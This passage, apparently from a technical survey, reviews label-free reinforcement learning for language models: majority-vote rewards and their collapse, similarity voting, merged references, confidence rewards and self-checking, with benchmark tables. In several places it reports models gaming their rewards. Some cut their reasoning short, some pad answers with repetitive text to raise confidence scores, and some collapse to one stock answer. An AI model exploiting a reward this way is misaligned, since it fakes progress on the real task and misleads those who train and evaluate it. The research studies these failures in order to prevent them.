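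To remove the shared parameter's effect, Ding ran the network twice on each input, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first. This cancels anything that pushes all outputs the same way. None of 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared push causes collapse, at least in this network.

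The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding used measurements taken before training to predict an average collapse rate of 46%, but the actual rate was 71%. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, which has many shared parameters whose influence changes during training.

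Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers about equally often across the training set. With a large enough bonus, it stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to around 50%. It had learned a rule that produced confident, balanced answers unrelated to the sums. A model can therefore vary its answers across problems and still have collapsed.

### Early lock-in

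Even without a collapse, models settle on one answer to individual questions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that chance plays a large part in which answer wins. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other option overtook the winner.

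The race is usually between the two options that lead at the start, and the luck of the first few votes can decide it. In the simplest case, where changing one option's score doesn't directly affect the others, the runner-up wins with probability

$$P \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap in log-odds between the two leading answers, $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, and $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. If the two answers start out equally likely, each wins half the time. If the gap equals $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the answer that starts behind wins 16% of the time. Chance matters less with smaller steps because the model takes more votes before one answer wins.

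In a real network, lowering the probability of an unpopular option also changes the scores of the two leaders, and may lower one more than the other. The runner-up can therefore be more likely to win from the start. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to predict the winners. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual results, even when up to 64 questions shared parameters. But all the answers were single letters, so the method doesn't directly apply to problems with long solutions and unlimited possible answers.

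These results qualify the sharpening theory, which assumes that the initial majority answer stays the same throughout training. That assumption is reasonable when one answer has a clear lead but not when two are close. The results also suggest that any remedy has to be applied early, because once the vote on a question is settled, it is almost impossible to reverse.

### Remedies that keep the vote

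**Smaller training sets** are the remedy for collapse with the best direct evidence. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was stable, and accuracy also rose on AIME. Ding's explanation is that the model settles on a separate answer to each problem before a shared answer can take over. Voting is therefore reasonably safe for adapting a model to a particular test, but keeping the set small rules out the large unlabelled collections that make label-free training attractive. Ding suggests training in small chunks or starting with problems on which the model is already confident, but hasn't tested either.

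Shafayat and colleagues also recommend stopping training at the peak, which takes a small set of problems with gold labels to find. Another option is to prepare the model better first. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Voting now improved the model, whereas training on the same problems without the reasoning didn't help. But the team had selected solutions with correct final answers, so this method still uses an answer key at an earlier stage.

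Other remedies change the reward. Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues compared several of them on Qwen3-8B in a paper on their training method, SCOPE. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 20.7 | 59.5 | 83.7 | 47.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.1 | 27.4 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 58.2 |
| Rephrased questions | 28.4 | 21.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 52.5 |
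| Vote plus novelty reward | 41.2 | 30.3 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 58.2 |
| Confidence-weighted votes in subgroups | 52.7 | 31.0 | 74.1 | 91.0 | 62.2 |

The comparison is of final accuracy, so it doesn't show how long each method would last before collapsing.

Training can use both the original question and a reworded version, and give the full reward only to an answer that wins the majority vote on both. This can expose mistakes that depend on the wording, but it doesn't protect against a model that answers 0 to everything, because 0 wins both votes.

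**Novelty terms** reward solutions that differ from the model's other solutions. If only the working has to differ, the model is still rewarded for always giving the same answer. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote extremely varied text before its stock answer. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of problems on which the samples give very few different answers. This slows the last stage of sharpening, but it also slows learning on problems where the model is nearly unanimous because it is right. Together with a more elaborate voting rule, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 from 22.1% with plain voting to 23.5%. Training on the gold labels for the same questions gave 62.7%.

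**Reliability weights** reduce the influence of close votes. In their work on pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the samples are divided, since a new set of samples might produce a different winner. This matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It helps when an unlucky set of samples produces the wrong winner, but not when the model's most probable answer is wrong, and it would treat a collapsed model's unanimous votes as perfectly reliable.

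Weiqin Wang and colleagues, whose SCOPE method had the highest average in the table, also weight each vote by the model's confidence in its solution. An answer with two high-confidence votes can therefore beat one with three low-confidence votes. They then divide the samples into subgroups and derive a pseudo-label from each, so one problem can have several pseudo-labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, SCOPE did slightly worse than plain voting on MATH-500 but better on the other three tests.

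None of these changes to the reward adds evidence from outside the model, as a vote restricted to solutions with machine-checked proofs would.

### If several answers are right

Suppose again that the question is to name a prime between 20 and 30, and the model answers 23 in some samples and 29 in others. Small training sets would still make sense, because they prevent one answer from spreading to unrelated problems. On this problem, though, the model would end up giving only one of the two primes, and noise in the first few votes could determine which.

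Reliability weights would make less sense for a problem with several correct answers. A close vote would lead the method to treat the problem as doubtful, even though every sample is correct. Rephrasing has a similar problem: if 23 wins the original vote and 29 wins the reworded one, the disagreement doesn't show whether either answer is wrong.

Giving less weight to near-unanimous problems would be more useful here than when only one answer is right, because it would help keep 29 from disappearing. Splitting the samples into subgroups could go further, by rewarding 23 in one group and 29 in another. But both methods would also protect a common wrong answer such as 27.

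## Voting by similarity when answers cannot be matched

Majority voting needs a program that can check whether two answers are the same. If a model translates one German sentence 64 times, it may produce 64 different English sentences, most of them acceptable, and each would get one vote. Several research groups have therefore replaced the vote count with a measure of how closely each response resembles the others.

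### The general form

Suppose a model gives the responses $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to one prompt, and a function $s(y_i, y_j)$ rates the similarity of two responses from 0 to 1. Similarity voting returns the response with the highest total similarity to the rest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(y_i, y_j).$$

Majority voting is the special case in which $s$ is 1 if two responses end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. If 18 of 40 samples end in 12, each of them has a total of 17, while each sample in a group of nine has a total of 8. The winner comes from the largest group, so its answer is the majority answer.

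Translation researchers know this formula as minimum Bayes risk decoding. It treats each of the model's other samples as a possible correct answer and picks the response most similar to them on average. Similarity to these samples is only useful if they are mostly good.

Exact matching sorts samples into separate groups, but with a graded similarity score, a response can win without belonging to any large group. If about half of a model's restaurant reviews are enthusiastic and about half are scathing, a lukewarm one may have the highest total similarity to the others because it is fairly close to both kinds.

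### Substitutes for an exact match

The strictest substitute is symbolic equality, which treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, but even this is hard to automate fully. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) used a language model to decide whether answers to MATH-500 problems matched the reference. The model agreed with human labels in 95.5% of 200 cases.

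Voting on computer programs can work by running every candidate on the same inputs, grouping those with identical outputs and picking one from the largest group. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. Voting raised accuracy from 41.9% for a random sample to 45.6% on database queries, and from 26.8% to 29.8% on Python code for data analysis. A faulty program can still be grouped with a correct one if the chosen inputs don't expose its mistakes.

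An automated prover can compare mathematical statements. Suppose a model translates an English theorem into the formal language Lean several times. One version may describe an even number as one that 2 divides, and another as one of the form 2*k*. If the prover can derive each version from the other, they belong in the same group. If it can't, they may still be equivalent, because the prover may have missed a proof. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, since each can be proved without the other, so the prover must use restricted methods or it will group unrelated theorems together. The vote only helps to choose the right formal statement, since Lean can check the proof itself.

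#### Same meaning

Outside formal languages, two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in a training method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). EMPO groups the sampled answers by meaning, and each answer's reward is the fraction of all samples that are in its group.

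Suppose the model is again asked for a prime between 20 and 30, and five samples answer 23, three answer 29 and two answer 27. EMPO gives these answers rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.96, −0.64 and −1.44. EMPO penalizes 29, which is also correct, less than a majority-vote reward would, but only because 29 is more common than the wrong answer, 27. The average reward is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.38. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every sample gives the same answer, so EMPO also sharpens the model.

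To limit reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues skip questions on which the samples disagree too much or too little. They measure disagreement by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. It is 0 when all samples agree.

EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for training on gold labels. Training Qwen2.5-7B with EMPO on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics and economics raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% with gold labels. Much of this second gain may have come from learning how to present an answer, because the original model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples.

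EMPO loosens the requirement that answers match exactly, but it still works mostly on questions with a unique answer. The questions its paper calls free-form are not open-ended tasks. A small language model compares only their final answers, and the tests are multiple choice.

#### Asking a model which response is most consistent

Chen and colleagues dropped the separate comparisons. Their method, Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the responses into one prompt and has the model select the most consistent one. This can work even when no two responses match. When one question called for a list of names and every list was different, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

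With eight responses from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, about the same as an ordinary vote (90.4%). On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions, 67.7% of the answers it chose were truthful, compared with 62.9% for a random response. But models are unreliable at counting across long prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16. In later tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse than random when choosing among 16 news summaries.

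#### Closeness of embeddings

The loosest substitute uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors can serve as the similarity score. If every vector $e_i$ has length 1, a response's total similarity, including its similarity to itself, is

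$$\sum_{j} e_i \cdot e_j = e_i \cdot \Big(\sum_{j} e_j\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the same for every response, so the vote selects the most typical response, the one whose vector points closest to the average direction.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, used this score to train models on translation and summarisation. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt, grouped them by embedding and kept only the largest group. They then trained the model to prefer the response with the highest average similarity over the one with the lowest. The table shows scores before and after training, on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference text.

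| Task | Measure | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | BLEU | 20.2 → 20.8 | 16.4 → 20.2 |
| French to English | BLEU | 24.3 → 24.7 | 19.7 → 21.8 |
| Russian to English | BLEU | 13.9 → 14.5 | 11.6 → 12.4 |
| Spanish to English | BLEU | 28.9 → 29.3 | 23.7 → 25.5 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L | 20.7 → 20.7 | 16.4 → 20.7 |
| Medical summaries | ROUGE-L | 29.5 → 29.7 | 18.8 → 29.6 |

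Llama-8B hardly improved. Qwen-7B gained much more, but on both kinds of summary it only reached Llama-8B's starting level. This suggests that the training mainly taught the weaker model to avoid bad outputs.

Some models improve even with random rewards, so Jiang and colleagues also trained on reversed pairs, in which the least typical response was the preferred one. The results were consistently worse than with the normal pairs, and nearly always worse than with no training. The similarity score therefore carried information about quality.

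The team points out that the vote is meaningful only if the candidates are fairly similar. Temperatures below 1.0 worked better than higher ones, and very high temperatures could break up the groups altogether. Discarding outliers was essential for Llama-1B, whose answers often went off topic, but made little difference for Qwen-1.5B.

### Where similarity voting helps most

Ontalvilla and colleagues compare results across tasks for a method that requires no training. They group the embeddings of a model's samples and return the sample nearest the centre of the largest group. The largest gains might be expected in translation and summarisation, where good responses share most of their content. The table compares a random sample with the one chosen from 256.

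| Task | Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Accuracy | 52.8 → 63.9 | 84.5 → 89.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | Accuracy | 66.0 → 70.1 | 83.5 → 88.1 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-1 | 29.2 → 30.0 | 27.8 → 28.2 |

The summaries gained least, although their ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words shared with a reference, aren't directly comparable with accuracy. With the larger Qwen3 32B they gained nothing. This is probably because the summaries share most of their content, so it matters little which one the program picks. Ontalvilla and colleagues add that word overlap may undervalue good paraphrases. Voting can help only if good responses resemble one another and some bad responses look different, which is often the case in mathematics.

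In the same experiments, looser matching scored lower than exact matching when both were possible. With 256 samples from Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, exact matching of final answers scored 71.9%, comparing embeddings of the final answers scored 69.2%, and comparing embeddings of the whole solutions scored 63.9%. Embeddings of whole solutions reflect the method as well as the answer, so they can differ even when two solutions reach the same answer.

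Choosing the solution farthest from the centre of all the samples gave Llama 30.0% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for a random sample. With Llama, choosing the solution nearest the centre did as well as looking for the largest group, but with Qwen3 8B it did worse, scoring 85.3% against 89.9%.

### Voting on passages instead of whole responses

A long response can be right in some places and wrong in others, so Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, vote on individual passages using what they call a consensus graph. Their program aligns five responses word by word, with an algorithm biologists use to compare proteins, and merges the wording that all five share. Where the responses differ, a second language model groups variants with the same meaning. The program keeps every passage found in a minimum fraction of the responses. The second model then repairs the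 grammar, or declines to answer if too little is left.

Voting on individual passages is especially good at removing invented content. When researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B for scientific references supporting false claims, it complied 76% of the time. Choosing the most typical of five whole responses barely changed this rate (75%), but keeping only passages found in at least half of the responses cut it to 11%. Invented references differ from sample to sample, so few appear often enough to be kept.

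The method also raised the share of biographical claims that a reference text supports. The largest improvement over an average response was 31% according to the paper's abstract and 56% according to its introduction. But the method removes true facts that appear in only one response, along with the errors. Ghosh and colleagues found that a lower threshold works better for famous people, because different responses about them tend to contain different true facts.

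Each step of a mathematical solution depends on the ones before, so splicing passages together would ruin it. The team instead uses the graph to find where solutions diverge and has the model check its work there. With five samples from Llama-3.3-70B, this scored 65% on MATH, compared with 59% for majority voting. With Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 70% and 68%.

The graphs also roughly measure how much responses have in common. Passages that all five responses shared averaged 7.7 words in biographies and 2.3 words in creative writing, where Ghosh and colleagues expect the method to be less useful.

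### Five drafts

Suppose a model writes five drafts of an essay. Drafts A, B and C are conventional and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. D and E are original in different ways, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to every other draft.

| Draft | Similarity to the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 3.0 |
| D or E | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 | 2.4 |

One of the conventional drafts wins. The calculation doesn't measure quality, so D gets 2.4 whether it is brilliant or incoherent. Exact matching would have given all five drafts a total of 0, which would at least have shown that there was no basis for choosing a draft. The two original drafts, D and E, would still lose if they were identical, because each would total only 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 2.8.

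If these totals served as rewards, GRPO would give each conventional draft an advantage of +0.82 and each original one −1.22. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap doesn't matter, and the advantages would be the same if D and E had a similarity of 0.89 to the other drafts instead of 0.6. Training would make original drafts rarer and the next vote more lopsided. The filter in Semantic Voting would probably discard D and E before scoring. That would avoid penalizing them, but the model would still learn only from the conventional drafts.

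### Are typical responses good ones?

One argument for similarity voting is that typical responses are often good. Models have learned from a lot of competent writing, and a draft may differ from the others because something went wrong. The results for the most distant solutions on MATH-500 and the reversed pairs in translation show that unusual responses tend to be worse on those tasks, but they do not show that the most typical response is better than other competent ones.

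An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that consistency may not be the best criterion for choosing among summaries. Choosing the most consistent of several summaries of government reports raised ROUGE-1 from 38.5 to 40.2. When they had the model choose the most detailed summary instead, the score rose to 42.4. The same change raised the score for summaries of television episodes from 31.7 to 33.0.

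A response may also resemble the others merely because it follows a habit that models share. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page word for word.

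The same team had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. The raters often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and average ratings were often close, so several different responses to one request can be about equally good. A similarity vote would still choose one of them, for reasons unrelated to what readers value. Researchers could test the defender's claim by checking whether people rate the more typical responses higher.

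Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores exaggerate how far models converge. Even when two responses to one prompt express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity is typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Much of the score reflects the shared topic and format. A voting program that relies on embeddings can therefore mistake two different ideas for agreement.

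But some of the convergence is real. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% used a river. People might also favour the river, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time, but neither team has a reliable set of human responses for comparison. A vote on content would pick a river nearly every time, even though the same samples also compared time to a pickpocket and a glacier. Being typical is reasonable evidence that a response isn't garbled or badly mistaken, but much weaker evidence that it is the best of several competent responses.

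### Merging samples into a new reference

A method that picks one of the samples cannot do better than the best of them. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write a new response based on all the samples, and use that response as a reference for training.

1. Sample eight responses from the current model.
2. Give all eight to a frozen copy of the original model, which writes one improved response that reconciles them.
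3. If the task has an exact answer, reward the samples that match the new response's answer.
4. If it doesn't, have the frozen copy write at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the new response. A separate model, GPT-4o, checks each sample against this rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

For a question about mildly raised blood pressure, the criteria might include suggesting exercise, recommending a visit to a doctor and not giving a definite diagnosis. A sample that meets four out of five criteria gets a reward of 0.8.

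The team tested the method on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Training improved the scores of three small models by up to 30% relative to their starting scores. For two of the three, the models' own rubrics worked about as well as the physicians'. For all three, the models' own rubrics worked better than having GPT-4o judge directly whether a sample matched the reference. Even without training, the merged responses scored higher than those chosen by any of the selection methods, including one in which the model picked its own best response.

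On MATH-500, merging eight samples from Qwen3 4B gave 85% accuracy, compared with 81% for majority voting. Rewriting a single sample gave 80%, so the improvement came from comparing samples and not just from another attempt. The merged answer differed from the majority answer on about 5% of problems and was right on 86% of those. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight samples were wrong, which is impossible with voting.

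The HealthBench results are not purely label-free, because they rely on GPT-4o, a stronger model from outside the system. GPT-4o also scored the final test, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o scores highly.

A rubric suits health advice because good replies to the same patient share requirements even when their wording differs. It could also be fairer to the two original drafts, which would earn full marks if they met every criterion in their own way. But the criteria describe a reference merged from five drafts, three of them conventional, so an original idea is rewarded only if it is kept in the reference and becomes one of the criteria. Jayalath and colleagues also found that improvement levels off as training makes the samples more alike, because the model then has fewer differences to reconcile.

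## Signals that compare no answers: confidence and checking

Voting, similarity scores and merging all need several responses to the same prompt. Confidence scores and checkers can score a response without comparing it with any other. A confidence score is computed from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, and a checker tests whether the response does what the question asked. Neither needs to test whether two answers are equal, so neither formally requires a unique answer.

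### Measuring confidence

At step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the model has a probability distribution $p_t$ over its vocabulary $V$, and a program draws one token $y_t$ from it. Self-certainty measures how far these distributions are, on average, from a uniform one:

$$r_{\text{SC}} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The reward is its negative, so that more concentrated distributions score higher:

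$$r_{\text{TE}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Sequence probability uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. It is their product, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$, but many researchers use the average log-probability, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$, instead. He et al. call this average "trajectory-level entropy".

The table works out the three measures for a single step and a vocabulary of four tokens.

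| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Log-probability of a likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.71 |
| 0.25 each | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The second row scores as less confident than the first on all three measures. But suppose the question asks for a prime between 20 and 30, and the two likely tokens are 23 and 29. Both are right, so the model will almost certainly answer correctly, yet it scores lower than a model that strongly favors only one of them.

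The measures differ in whether they can give different rewards to responses in the same group. Suppose each response is a single token, and the model answers 23 in half its samples, 29 in 30% and the wrong answer 27 in 20%. Self-certainty and entropy depend on the distribution, not on the token drawn, so every sample gets the same reward and GRPO has no signal to train on. With log-probability as the reward, the advantages are +0.92 for 23, −0.48 for 29 and −1.59 for 27. This reward favors the most common answer, much as a vote does, even though no program compares the answers.

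### Does confidence go with correctness?

Confidence rewards rely on the assumption that a model is right more often when it is more certain. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, base this assumption on earlier observations that models are less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that the model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and warns that training can gradually weaken the link between confidence and correctness.

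Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The table compares the results, in percent, with those from the other rewards they tried. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

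Self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but much better on code, which the model had not trained on. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole solution and not just its final answer.

Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematical ability. The same method raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but it also made the model's often repetitive outputs coherent.

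The experiment also included AlpacaEval, an open-ended test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. Training on confidence raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3.7% to 7.1%, and training on gold mathematics labels raised it to 6.9%. The model had probably become better at following instructions in general, so this result is only weak evidence that confidence can identify a good open-ended reply.

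### Five rewards and their failures

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. In theory, all five rewards sharpen the model, but they failed in different ways.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty was unusually insensitive to settings such as the number of samples, but it brought little improvement.

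Rewarding the raw sequence probability led to very short outputs, because the model can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a response whose tokens each have a probability of 95% scores 0.077 if it has 50 tokens and 0.006 if it has 100.

The two entropy rewards led to repetition. Both are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. If a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4, repeating a phrase for another 300 tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.11 without changing the answer.

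He et al. suggest that dividing by length would probably remove the bias towards short outputs, but later results on programming cast doubt on this. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, each averaged over response length. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while training on test results left them at about 5,300. The responses also became more repetitive, so the two failures can occur together.

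Training on confidence raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench at first, then lowered it. The model trained with the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% for the model trained on test results after 100 steps. The model trained with self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The early gains may have come partly from more responses finishing within the 8,192-token limit, since responses initially averaged 7,300 tokens. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit for evaluation, the model trained on test results scored 17.9% at step 80, and the best confidence-trained model scored 14.7%.

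Many different programs can solve the same problem, so these early gains did not require a unique answer. The later collapse resembles the one in mathematics, which suggests that it comes from rewarding confidence rather than from the kind of answer.

### Confidence where many continuations are good

In writing, a model may be uncertain about the next word because it doesn't know something or because many words would do, and a confidence reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If a model writing a biography divides its probability among ten possible birth years, at least nine of them are wrong, whereas ten different next words may all be good when a story introduces a stranger.

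*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured how improbable good fiction is under language models. A model read the beginning of a published story and wrote the next sentence, and Sui compared the probabilities it gave to its own sentence and to the author's. By the median measurement for each model, the author's sentence was 2 to 3.9 times as surprising, where surprise is the average negative log-probability per token. Part of this gap is expected, since a model's own samples are usually probable under that model. On a measure meant to correct for this, the authors' sentences were also less predictable from the preceding story.

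A separate model, trained on expert preferences, rated the quality of the passages. More surprising sentences tended to get slightly higher ratings, with average correlations of 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models' own. In about a third of the comparisons, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and then fell. These relationships are very weak, but they run in the wrong direction for a confidence reward, which relies on less surprising text being better.

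Yet rewarding confidence can improve writing a little. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 samples of good writing, then trained it on new prompts with the average log-probability as the reward. The model's average across nine writing scores, given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, rose from 72.3 after fine-tuning to 74.2. But its outputs became less varied and relied more on stock phrases, which the team calls "triviality bias".

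To counter it, they added a term that favours the words that fine-tuning had made more likely:

$$r = \log \pi_s(y) + k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y)\big)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_s(y)$ is the probability of token $y$ after fine-tuning and $\pi_b(y)$ is its probability before, while $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The factor $(1-\pi_s(y))^{\lambda}$ is close to 0 when the token was already almost certain, so obvious words get almost no bonus. This raised the average score to 75.9. Keeping only the bonus, without the plain log-probability, lowered it to 68.3, below the score before reinforcement learning. Confidence therefore seems to help keep text coherent, even though it favours obvious words.

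The team also had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. From each text, a program then took the same number of sentences with the highest reward and counted how many matched the models' picks. The match was 20.7% when the reward was plain confidence and 35.8% with the corrected reward. On average, the best sentences scored slightly lower on plain confidence than the rest (−1.11 against −1.08).

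This method isn't label-free, because the fine-tuning used examples of good writing and each training group included a reference text. Confidence may still help catch garbled passages or invented facts in open-ended writing, but these results give little reason to use it to choose between two competent drafts.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some problems take a long search to solve but are easy to check. A student may need an hour to find an integral, but a program can quickly test a proposed answer by comparing numerical values at a few points. He et al. see using this difference as one of two promising ways to move beyond signals based on the probabilities a model already assigns to its outputs. The other is to derive rewards from unlabelled text, for example by having a model predict what comes next.

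In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 3, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 24, one solution is (8 − 6) × 3 × 4 and another is 6 × (3 × 4 − 8). There are 7,680 ways to arrange four different numbers, three operations and the brackets, although many are equivalent. Checking one expression requires only doing its three operations and confirming that it uses each number once.

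Countdown answers are easy to check but not unique, whereas AIME answers are often both. A vote on expressions would split between the two solutions above, but a checker accepts both without being given either in advance.

### A model checking its own sums

He and colleagues used 4,000 Countdown puzzles to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. They had the model write an expression, then prompted it to check the numbers, evaluate the expression and reply True or False. For comparison, they trained the same models with a confidence reward (the average log-probability) and with the verdicts of an ordinary program that evaluates the expression correctly.

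The paper is ambiguous about what scored the outputs. It calls the model's own verdict the training reward, but it also states that the program was used "for reward score computation". Most plausibly, the model's verdict was the reward in the self-checking runs, and the program supplied the reward only in the comparison runs and measured accuracy in all of them. The team tracked how often the self-checking rewards were correct, and they would always have been correct if the program had supplied them.

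On this reading, self-checking worked much better than confidence for both models. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began producing wrong expressions that it accepted as right, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of correct expressions rose throughout.

The signal was still far from perfect. After the recovery, the accuracy of the rewards stabilised somewhere above the 50% that random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no verdict. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the team tried. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

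He and colleagues classify self-checking as an external reward, like a compiler or a proof checker, which stays equally reliable as the model improves. That description fits the ordinary program better than the model's own verdict, which depends on the model's ability to do arithmetic and follow the prompt. Countdown gives no practical reason to use the model as the checker, because the program uses less compute and is always right. The experiment is useful as a test of what might happen on tasks that have no such program.

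### JURY-RL: a vote followed by a proof

Most competition problems don't allow an answer to be checked by substituting it back in. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to look for a formal proof that the answer is right.

1. Sample eight solutions to a problem and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Have a second model translate the problem and the candidate answer into a Lean statement, in up to eight versions.
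3. Have a third model choose a version that means the same as the original problem.
4. Have a fourth model try up to 16 times to prove the statement, and let Lean check each attempt.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, give a reward of 1 to the solutions with the candidate answer and 0 to the rest.
6. If it doesn't, use a fallback reward that favours the more popular of the other answers.

The failure to find a proof doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, because the translation or the search may have failed. The fallback is meant to keep the model learning without rewarding an unproved majority. Let $\alpha$ be the candidate's share of the samples and $c$ a small constant. For a sample $i$ with a different answer, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the other dissenting samples that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of these fractions. The reward is

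$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the candidate answer,}\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose four samples give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. With $c = 0.01$, the value in the experiments, the rewards are −0.0025, +0.086 and −0.2475, which GRPO turns into advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The unproved majority answer is barely penalized, the second answer is reinforced, and the third is penalized most, even if it is right. The fallback is therefore another vote, among the answers outside the majority.

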